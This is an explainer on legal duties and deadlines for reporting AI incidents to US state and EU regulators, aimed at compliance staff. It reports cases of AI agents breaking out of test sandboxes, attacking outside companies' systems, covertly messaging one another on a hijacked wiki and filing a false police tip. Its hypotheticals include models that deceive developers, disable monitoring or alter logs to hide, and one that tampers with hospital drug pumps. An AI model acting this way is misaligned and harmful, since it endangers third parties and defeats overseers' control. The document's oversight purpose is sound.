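# Reporting AI incidents to regulators on a deadline, and testing that the reports get through

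## Who must report what, to whom and by when

In AI incident reporting, a company that builds an AI system notifies a government body when the system has caused serious harm or escaped the company's control. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear operators have had to report incidents for decades, but the duty is new for AI developers. California's requirement took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union is phasing in its own between 2025 and 2028. Developers have between 24 hours and 15 days to report, depending on the law and the harm.

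Suppose a developer runs a large model in New York in spring 2027. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, one of its engineers discovers that the model, while working inside the company, has used deception to disable part of the monitoring meant to contain it. She tells the safety lead on call, who calls a company lawyer. On Saturday the lawyer concludes that state law requires a report and asks the compliance manager to send one. The manager sends it on Sunday evening, and an official in the state's Department of Financial Services opens it at 9 a.m. on Monday. New York allows 72 hours, so the deadline is 6 p.m. that day. Although nobody delayed much, the official learns of the incident only nine hours before the deadline.

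The people, organisations and channels between the engineer's discovery and the official make up the *reporting chain*. A *hand-off* is a step in which one person or body passes the report to the next, and this chain has four. The safety lead, the lawyer and the manager are *intermediaries*, who belong neither to the team that found the incident nor to the regulator. A *channel* is the means of a hand-off, such as a web portal, a telephone line or an email inbox. The *direct line* is the channel that a rule or agreement names as the normal way to reach the regulator, and a *fallback* is the channel people use when the direct line fails. The *clock start* is the event from which the legal deadline runs, usually discovery rather than the incident itself. An *acknowledgement* is the receiver's confirmation that a responsible person has the report. In the New York example, the company met its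 legal duty by sending the report on Sunday, but without an acknowledgement it could not have known that night whether anyone had read it.

### The rules side by side

Five rules matter most to developers of large models. Three are state laws with nearly the same structure: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, as finalized in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. The other two are Articles 55 and 73 of the EU AI Act of 2024.

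| Law | Who reports | Receiving body | Deadline | Channel named in the rule | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | A "mechanism" that the office must set up | $1 million per violation; large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A "mechanism" that the office must set up | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; large developers only | 1 January 2027 |
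| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 72 hours | A "mechanism" that the agency must set up | As in New York | 1 January 2027 |
| All three states, if death or serious injury is imminent | Frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours | None | As for each state | With each law |
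| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code of Practice | None; the Commission supplies a template | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days at most; less for the gravest cases | None | As for Article 55 where the AI Office supervises; otherwise under national rules | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

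### California, New York and Illinois

All three states place the duty to report on a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only a "large frontier developer", whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, risks the civil penalty, which the state's attorney general must seek in court. A developer with less revenue must still report, but these penalty clauses do not apply to it if it fails to. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities doing academic research.

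Developers must report "critical safety incidents", a term that the three legislatures define in almost identical words. A report needs only a few paragraphs. The receiving office's mechanism must collect the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of the model. Developers may send an amended report when they learn more, so they do not need to finish investigating before they file.

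New York and Illinois set a reporting deadline one fifth as long as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed on 6 July, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance* (2026). The Illinois act differs in requiring developers to report to two bodies, the emergency agency and the Attorney General. The agency must consult the Attorney General on the design of the reporting mechanism, so it might build one that serves both, but nothing in the act makes delivery to one count as delivery to the other.

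If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to disclose it to an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". The legislatures mention law enforcement and public safety agencies with jurisdiction but leave the choice to the developer. The right authority might be the FBI for a cyberattack on a hospital, or a local fire service for a chemical release. A company that finds the right contacts in advance won't spend part of the 24 hours looking for them. Whether the urgent notice replaces the ordinary report is arguable, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act make the longer deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule. Sending both is safer, since the authority that receives the urgent notice may never pass it on to the state's AI office.

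The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to a secure web portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. As of August 2026, the page listed no telephone number or hours when staff monitor the portal. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Each of these filings shows the developer whether its access still works.

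New York's and Illinois's statutes give no web address, form or telephone number for incident reports, and set no date by which a reporting mechanism must be ready. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, gives 1 January 2027 as the Illinois act's effective date, the same day as New York's. A developer that will owe reports from that day should have each receiving office's address in writing before the end of December 2026, along with the name of the unit that reads the reports.

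New York and Illinois require every large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement naming a first, a second and a third contact for official inquiries. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the details change materially. Failing to file, or to correct false information, can cost a developer $1,000 a day. The statutes do not require regulators to give developers the names of any contacts.

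The receiving offices in California, New York and Illinois must review developers' reports, but the laws set no deadline for the review and don't require anyone to confirm receipt. Outsiders will learn only slowly how the channels perform, through anonymised summaries that the offices must publish yearly from 1 January 2027 in California, from 2028 in New York and from 2029 in Illinois.

### The European Union

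Article 55 of the AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the most capable models on the EU market. The act presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American states' threshold, so a model can fall under the EU rule but none of the state laws. The provider must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal. The report goes to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

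The figures in days come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply. Its European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the time for an initial report according to the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or their copying out by the model itself
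- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU fundamental-rights law

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the rule applies even if the provider only suspects a causal link with reasonable likelihood. The provider sends an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. A provider that has not signed the Code does not have to meet these exact deadlines but is still bound by Article 55. It would have to persuade the AI Office that it reported without undue delay, and the Code's deadlines are the obvious standard for judging that.

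An initial report under the Code has seven parts: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the provider's response, and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. If the provider does not yet know something, it says so in the report and files anyway. The Commission has published a template, but act legal points out that it has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, although the Code requires all three. Providers should write the status at the top themselves.

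The template specifies what a report must contain but not how to deliver it. The Code's rule on timing names the AI Office as the recipient but gives no inbox, portal or telephone number, and neither does act legal's commentary on the template. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that signatories must also send the AI Office their full safety framework within five business days of approving it. They could use that exchange to ask where to send an urgent report on a Sunday and who will answer.

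According to the Future of Life Institute, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Union's *Article 73* (2024) covers a different class, "high-risk" AI systems, which are built into regulated products or used in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. It must do so immediately after establishing a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at the latest. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption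 of critical infrastructure.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the timetable and, for some companies, who receives their reports. Obligations for high-risk systems had been due to start on 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a stand-alone system already on the market by 2 December 2027 comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards.

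The first Article 73 report will probably be due no earlier than December 2027, because the duty covers high-risk systems and the rules for those systems don't apply until then. However, Article 73 may already apply, since it is in the AI Act's chapter on monitoring after sale, outside the chapter that holds the high-risk requirements, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* lists 2 August 2026 as the date on which the act's remaining provisions generally began to apply. A provider that already sells a high-risk system in Europe should have a lawyer check the dates in the amended Article 113.

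The change in who receives reports affects large AI developers most. The AI Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems inside the very largest online platforms and search engines. Orrick explains that providers of these systems will send their serious incident reports to the AI Office. A developer that sells a hiring tool built on its own model would therefore report to the AI Office, while a start-up that builds the same tool on another company's model would report to a national authority.

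The Omnibus also extends the fines in Article 99(4) to any breach of the act by companies that the AI Office supervises, including breaches that the article's original list left out. The AI Office can add periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to force a company to obey a decision or submit to an inspection.

### One incident, six deliveries

A developer that operates in all three states and in Europe may have to follow all of these reporting timetables at once. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and use them to cause an injury, and the developer learns of both at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. If the danger to life continues, it must alert an appropriate authority by noon on Tuesday. It must report to the New York office, the Illinois agency and the Illinois Attorney General by noon on Thursday. The Code's five days for stolen weights end on Saturday 6 March,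 and California's 15 days end on 16 March. If the developer sends its first European report on that Saturday, the first update is due by 3 April.

A single form based on the Code's seven parts would serve all five receivers that want a full report. Those parts cover everything the states require except why the incident meets the state definition and whether it arose from internal use, so the form would need to add those two items. The company could send it to all five by the Thursday. California and Brussels would receive a less detailed first report than they might have had a few days later, but the rules on amended and intermediate reports allow for this.

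### US federal policy

No federal incident-reporting system generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it, according to a September 2026 explainer by CNA, the Singapore news broadcaster. Other rules cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice of certain leaks of personal data, and companies in health care and finance have federal duties of their own. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it under any of these rules if there was no leak, no harm to consumers and no effect on investors.

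That arrangement came under pressure in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNA later reported that OpenAI and other firms had since disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

President Donald Trump responded on 4 October by creating a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said on 17 October that a central priority was to establish how AI companies report incidents and how government and industry respond. He also said, "If your product does that, you are responsible." But MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, describes mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering. Its account of the interview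 does not include who would receive reports, a deadline or a penalty, so a company cannot build a reporting chain on it. The task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to send the president its recommendations. That is a month after the New York and Illinois duties begin.

At a meeting on 12 November, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead and the task force's vice chair, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA. Members also discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks, power companies and emergency services, to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. They discussed this protection for organizations that an AI-powered attack might hit, not for a developer whose model carried out the attack.

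A federal standard could still change developers' reporting obligations to the states. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let the state office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer may then declare that it will comply by following the federal version. New York also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it sends the original to the federal authority. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits. Even a federal standard with no penalty of its own, such as a guidance document, could become enforceable this way, because a developer that has opted in violates state law if it fails to meet the standard. The state deadlines apply until an office designates a standard and the developer makes its declaration.

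Congress also has proposals before it, including a bill that, according to CNA's explainer, would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. The behaviour itself would trigger the report, so the duty would apply to test results that current federal rules do not cover.

### Reports that the law requires and information that companies choose to share

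Much of the federal activity concerns voluntary information sharing, in which companies exchange details of threats, weaknesses and attacks with each other or with government, and each decides what to send and when. Incident reporting, by contrast, is compulsory under laws that set who must report, to whom and by when, and usually a penalty for not reporting.

The main American statute for voluntary exchanges of threat data is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability under wiretapping and surveillance rules when they monitor their systems and share such data. CNA reported in November that the act was due to expire in December 2026. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in late September is also voluntary. Trump called its principles "morally binding", but regulators cannot enforce them. The state laws in California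 and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents with models below the frontier threshold.

The legal protections also differ. Incident reports under the three state laws are exempt from public-records requests, but the offices that receive them may share them with other parts of government. In the EU, the Code's signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether that principle will hold in practice. Neither protection applies when a developer only describes an incident to another company in a threat-sharing group.

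A developer that has told one part of government may also believe, wrongly, that it has reported. When Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, federal officials told the company to help the affected bodies patch their systems, according to Clayton's account in MeriTalk and on the programme. Such contact can be fast and useful, but the developer must still report through California's portal and to New York's office. A call to the FBI might satisfy the 24-hour rule if the FBI is the appropriate authority for the incident, but the developer would still have to send the 72-hour and 15-day reports.

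## Deciding whether a report is owed and when the clock starts

Before sending any message, a company has to decide whether the event meets a legal definition and when the deadline began to run. In the New York example, a lawyer made the first decision on Saturday, and nobody consciously made the second. The company assumed that its 72 hours had begun when the engineer noticed the deception on Friday evening. Counting from the lawyer's conclusion would have given it most of an extra day, but might have been wrong.

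### Two definitions of a reportable incident

California, New York and Illinois require a report of a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
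- a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring

The last form requires no injury, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls this an exceptionally high bar for a report that takes little effort to write. The paper adds that governments learn little from a law covering only disasters that they would not learn anyway.

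The EU AI Act sets a much lower threshold for a "serious incident". It defines one as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, even without a loss of control.

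The European Commission interpreted these terms in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, issued for consultation in September 2025. A rights breach counts only if it interferes significantly with people's rights on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity. Property damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price to count. The draft covers high-risk systems and leaves general-purpose models to the Code of Practice and separate guidelines, so a developer of large models can use it only as an analogy.

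| Event | California, New York, Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A lift's AI safety system fails and a passenger dies | No | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| A hiring tool rejects candidates by ethnicity | No | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes under the Code, within five days |
| A model deceives its developer to disable monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Yes, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not |
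| An agent breaks into another company's servers, and nobody is hurt | Probably not | Disputed |

### The 2026 break-ins under American law

The last row of the table describes most of the incidents that made news in 2026. In the best known incident, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the sandbox with code packages, and used it to reach the internet. They began attacking Hugging Face on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German news report, and then entered its production systems to take the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were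 responsible.

Arnold and Llerena went through the state definition element by element. The three forms that require harm do not apply, because nobody was injured and the financial loss was limited. Whether the remaining form, deception, applies depends on facts that OpenAI had not published. The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means they had, and public accounts did not show whether they tried to hide it. The condition about testing is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside the sandbox, not to elicit deception.

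The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report. One could argue that an agent attacking a real company without instructions shows such an increase, but they answer that most gains in capability raise the potential for harm, and that this incident fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. They also object that, to decide whether it must report, a developer needs to know whether a model deceived it and what the episode implies about risk, which it often can't tell until it has investigated.

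Other break-ins fit the definition less well. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems after guessing credentials that it believed were within the scope of its test. Because it thought it had permission, it was hardly deceiving its developer. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition.

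The White House has asked for more than the states require. Its Super Intelligence Force declared in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Without a definition of an incident or a starting point for "immediately", a compliance manager cannot work out when a report is due.

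### The Hugging Face case under EU law

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, at the end of July, Commission officials said OpenAI had told them about the attack, and Anthropic about its own incident, before the public knew. Fischer and Presta describe OpenAI's contact as a report to the AI Office. The office judged the disclosure insufficient, and by mid-October it was investigating both companies.

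So far the investigation consists of requests for information, which are formal demands the AI Office can make before it opens proceedings. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office may evaluate a model itself if the answers fall short. Hardwareluxx noted that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI owed a report, partly because they dispute whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing. Article 55 applies once a provider has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the act is "product legislation", built on concepts such as placing on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions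 of interpretation. Four members of the European Parliament, including the act's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, have also argued that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. They were criticising the law, but their argument also supports a company that did not report.

According to the Commission, a provider's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The act's preamble gives this view some support. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* reproduces a passage under which providers should report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not create duties by themselves. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic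 e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official with a narrower position, that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they become applicable when a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The second dispute is over harm. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the damage to property was limited, so Fischer and Presta think the statutory definition arguably does not cover the attack. Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. No court has settled either dispute.

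OpenAI was in a weaker position than a company outside the Code because it had agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. If it first linked its agents to the attack when Hugging Face published its statement on 16 July, the five days ended on 21 July, the day OpenAI went public. The Commission's complaint, however, was about the content of OpenAI's disclosure, and a briefing can be early enough but still lack the information the regulator needs.

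Another OpenAI incident shows that the reporting threshold is unsettled. In May the company's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv added that the law does not make clear how serious an event must be before the duty to report applies.

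In the other case, OpenAI did file a report. Its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, generated about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. The Commission would not disclose when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether it met the "without undue delay" standard.

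Filing is the sensible course in such cases for a company that has signed the Code. An unnecessary report takes some staff time and regulatory attention, but a missing one can lead to a fine. A company that relied on the argument about unreleased models would also be the first to test it in court.

### Near misses

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories do not have to report near misses to the AI Office, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found the term in three of the Code's measures. Signatories must draw on near misses when identifying risks. If a near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, they must reassess their safety framework and may also have to update the report on that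 model.

Arnold and Llerena would go further and make some of these events reportable. They propose requiring reports of the events most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. A developer would have to report a theft of weights or a loss of control even if no harm followed, as well as unexpected behaviour and failures of safety or security. They would keep these reports light and use the narrow definitions only for more burdensome disclosures. The proposal's weakness is that "unexpected" is also hard to define, which is partly why they want an agency to have the power to refine the list by regulation.

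A company can prepare for either regime with a single log. For every event that someone considered reporting, the log should record when staff noticed the event, which definitions they checked, who decided and why. If a regulator later disagrees with the decision, the company can use the log to show that it made one and when. The log also establishes when a deadline would have started.

### Four moments at which a clock could start

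An incident has at least four dates. *Occurrence* is when the event happens. *Detection* is when a person at the company first notices a problem or a monitoring system first flags one. *Confirmation* is when investigators establish what happened and which model was involved. *Legal awareness* is when the law treats the company as knowing about the incident, which a court or regulator might place at detection, at confirmation or somewhere in between.

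None of the rules for AI developers starts the clock when an incident occurs. California starts it when the developer discovers the incident but does not define discovery. If an engineer sees altered logs, the company could argue that it has not discovered a "critical safety incident" until it knows enough to apply the definition. The EU Code leaves less room for that argument, because a signatory does not have to be sure of the causal link. In most cases, its clock therefore starts soon after detection.

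The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems similarly counts the 15, ten and two days from when the provider "becomes aware" of the serious incident, but does not specify whose knowledge counts or how certain that person must be. It is clearer about causation. A malfunction causes harm if the harm would not have occurred, or would probably not have occurred, without it. An indirect link is enough, as when a system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. (Makers of AI medical devices report under Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights.) Harm due to a user's wrong and unexpected use of the system does not count.

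A disruption of critical infrastructure is reportable within two days only if it is serious and irreversible. In the draft, the Commission wants an initial report even if the provider does not know by then whether it can repair the damage. This suggests that a provider should also report while it is still unsure about causation, though a provider's lawyer could contest that inference.

The drawback of starting the clock at discovery is that a report can be on time long after the incident. In a Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a police website on unsolved murders on 18 July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the delay "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in October 2026 in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The tip was probably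 not a critical safety incident. But if it had been, a report to the state in early October, about eleven weeks after the event, would probably have met California's 15-day deadline.

Counting a deadline from discovery makes sense because a company cannot report an incident it does not know about. It also means that a developer with poor monitoring can meet every deadline, so compliance is weak evidence that regulators learn of incidents soon after they happen. A company that wants to know how well its reporting chain works should record the time from occurrence to detection separately from the time from detection to report.

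Outsiders can also detect incidents. Independent researchers found the agents on the German wiki, which none of the monitoring in place had caught. An email from a researcher may start the clock, even if it sits in a general inbox for days. Under the Commission's draft, organisations that use a high-risk system must tell its provider of a serious incident within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the organisation takes on the provider's reporting duties. Staff who handle security tips and customer complaints need instructions to record when each message arrives and pass on anything that could be an incident.

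Reviewing old records raises a similar problem. When Anthropic reviewed its 140,000 runs, each break-in it found could have started a new deadline if it had been reportable. A company planning such a review should have someone ready to judge findings as they appear, since the deadline for the first could pass before the review is complete.

### Filing early with gaps

When it is uncertain when the clock started, the safest response is to send a short report at once, state what is missing and update it later. The Code and the state laws allow this, and Article 73 permits an incomplete initial report if a provider needs one to meet the deadline. European cybersecurity law requires operators of essential services to report in stages, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

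An investigation can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73, a provider may not alter a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the cause until it has told the authorities. The Commission's draft gives software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as examples of such changes. A provider that wants to finish its investigation before reporting may therefore have to notify the authorities to continue.

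After its agent entered an Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting for its internal investigation to finish.

Companies have reasons to hesitate before filing early, because some reports will describe events that turn out not to matter and regulators have limited capacity to read them. The AI Office has about 125 staff, and the Commission's draft defends the "serious" threshold as a filter against information that requires no action. These are fair objections to sending long reports about everything, but they are weaker against a one-page notice that states whether the danger is continuing and what the company still has to establish, because an official can sort such notices quickly.

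Lawyers worry more that a plaintiff or prosecutor will use the report as an admission. Hennis believes the drafters of the Code included its no-admission statement to stop providers from arguing that ambiguous events fall below the threshold. But that statement does not bind a court hearing a victim's claim, and the report may lead to action well before any trial. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) warns that national authorities must take appropriate measures, which can include a recall, within seven days of receiving a report under Article 73. A company can reduce the risk by reporting observations and leaving out conclusions about fault. For example, it can write that an agent connected to a server at 02:00 without writing that its safeguards were inadequate. Some risk will remain, and the company has to weigh it against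 the penalty for not reporting.

Early facts may also be wrong. After the wiki filing, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take. The Commission can fine a provider that supplies incomplete information, so a vague first notice is also risky if nothing follows it. To reduce these risks, a company can mark each statement as confirmed or suspected, list the open questions and say when it will send the next update. The AI Office's reaction to the Hugging Face disclosure suggests that regulators will judge a company on the whole sequence of reports.

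Arnold and Llerena warn that writing a report can distract the people trying to stop the incident. In such cases, they would let a company send a simple notice first and a thorough report after the event, or when officials ask for one. They think many events, including the Hugging Face breach, could have longer deadlines, while a few severe ones need a rapid response from the police and others.

A developer's own disclosure policy can encourage delay. When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, it promised a framework within weeks for disclosing cases of misalignment. The framework it adopted that month has a slower track for cases that affect third parties. Delaying publication makes sense in those cases, because the victim may need time to fix the vulnerability before others learn of it, but that reason does not apply to a confidential report to a regulator. Incidents that affect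 third parties are also the ones most likely to meet a legal definition of harm, so a company with two tracks should monitor the statutory deadline separately from both.

### One incident with two possible clocks

Suppose a developer with offices in New York and California uses an agent for internal engineering work in April 2027. All times below are New York time.

- Monday 5 April, 02:00: the agent alters its activity logs to hide what it is doing, leaves the company's network and changes settings on drug pumps at a hospital (occurrence).
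- Tuesday 6 April, 10:00: an engineer notices gaps in the logs and a connection to the hospital (detection).
- Thursday 8 April, 16:00: investigators establish that the agent altered the logs itself and changed the pumps, some of which the hospital has yet to find (confirmation).
- Friday 9 April, 11:00: a lawyer concludes that this is a critical safety incident.

The company could count from the engineer's observation or from the lawyer's conclusion.

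| Rule | Due if the clock starts at detection | Due if the clock starts at the lawyer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, imminent danger to life | Wednesday 7 April, 10:00 | Saturday 10 April, 11:00 |
| 72 hours, New York and Illinois | Friday 9 April, 10:00 | Monday 12 April, 11:00 |
| 15 days, California | Wednesday 21 April, 10:00 | Saturday 24 April, 11:00 |

The two starting points are 73 hours apart. If the clock starts at the earlier one, New York's 72-hour deadline passes an hour before the company's lawyer finishes. If it starts at the later one, a report sent to California 19 days after the agent reached the pumps could still be on time.

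The 24-hour rule is the most open to argument, because the engineer may not have known on Tuesday that anyone's life was in danger. But an unexplained connection from a misbehaving agent to a hospital justifies calling the hospital and the police that morning. The company should send the New York and Illinois notices before 10:00 on Friday, with the legal question marked as open, and can add the lawyer's conclusion in an amended report that afternoon.

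## Mapping the hand-offs between developer and regulator

The hospital example left out the people and inboxes between the engineer and the state official. Any of them can delay a notice for hours or weeks. A company that has never written down its reporting chain usually finds out where the delay was only afterwards. Mapping the chain lets it look for slow hand-offs before an incident.

### What to record for each hand-off

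The map is a table with one row per hand-off. Each row names the sender, the receiver and the channel, and then gives the hours when someone attends to that channel, the time allowed, any approval the sender needs, and the proof that the receiver has the report. The time allowed runs from the moment the sender has the information to the moment the receiver has it. The New York company in the first example, which has 72 hours to file, could fill in its map like this:

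| Sender | Receiver | Channel | Hours covered | Time allowed | Approval needed | Proof of receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Safety lead on call | Paging system | All hours | 1 hour | None | Lead answers the page |
| Safety lead | Company lawyer | Telephone, then incident log | All hours, with a deputy | 3 hours | None | Lawyer signs the log |
| Lawyer | Compliance manager | Incident log and telephone | All hours while an incident is open | 20 hours | Lawyer's decision that a report is owed | Manager signs the log |
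| Compliance manager | Department of Financial Services | Not yet known | Not yet known | 24 hours | None | Reply from a named official |

The allowances add up to 48 hours, which leaves a day for a fallback if the state's channel is down. The company can use the two unknown cells to decide what to ask the department. If the department says nobody reads reports at weekends, the manager cannot expect a reply within 24 hours of a Friday night incident and will need another way to reach an official.

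Approvals need a time limit and a default action if the limit passes. Without them, one unreachable lawyer can stop a report. The company could decide that if the lawyer has not ruled within 20 hours, the manager sends a short notice with the legal question marked as open.

Under "hours covered", the useful figure is the longest time a message can wait. If staff check an inbox "once a day", that can be nearly 48 hours rather than 24, because they might check it just after midnight on Thursday and then late in the evening on Friday.

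The map is easier to draw backwards, starting with the official who has to act on the report and working out who will hand it to them. People who start from the engineer tend to stop where their own company sends the report. Each branch in the chain of hand-offs needs its own row.

### The Medicare portal breach

Outsiders can rarely trace how an AI incident report was passed along. One Australian case is an exception, because in November 2026 the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's Information Age, arranges them into a timeline.

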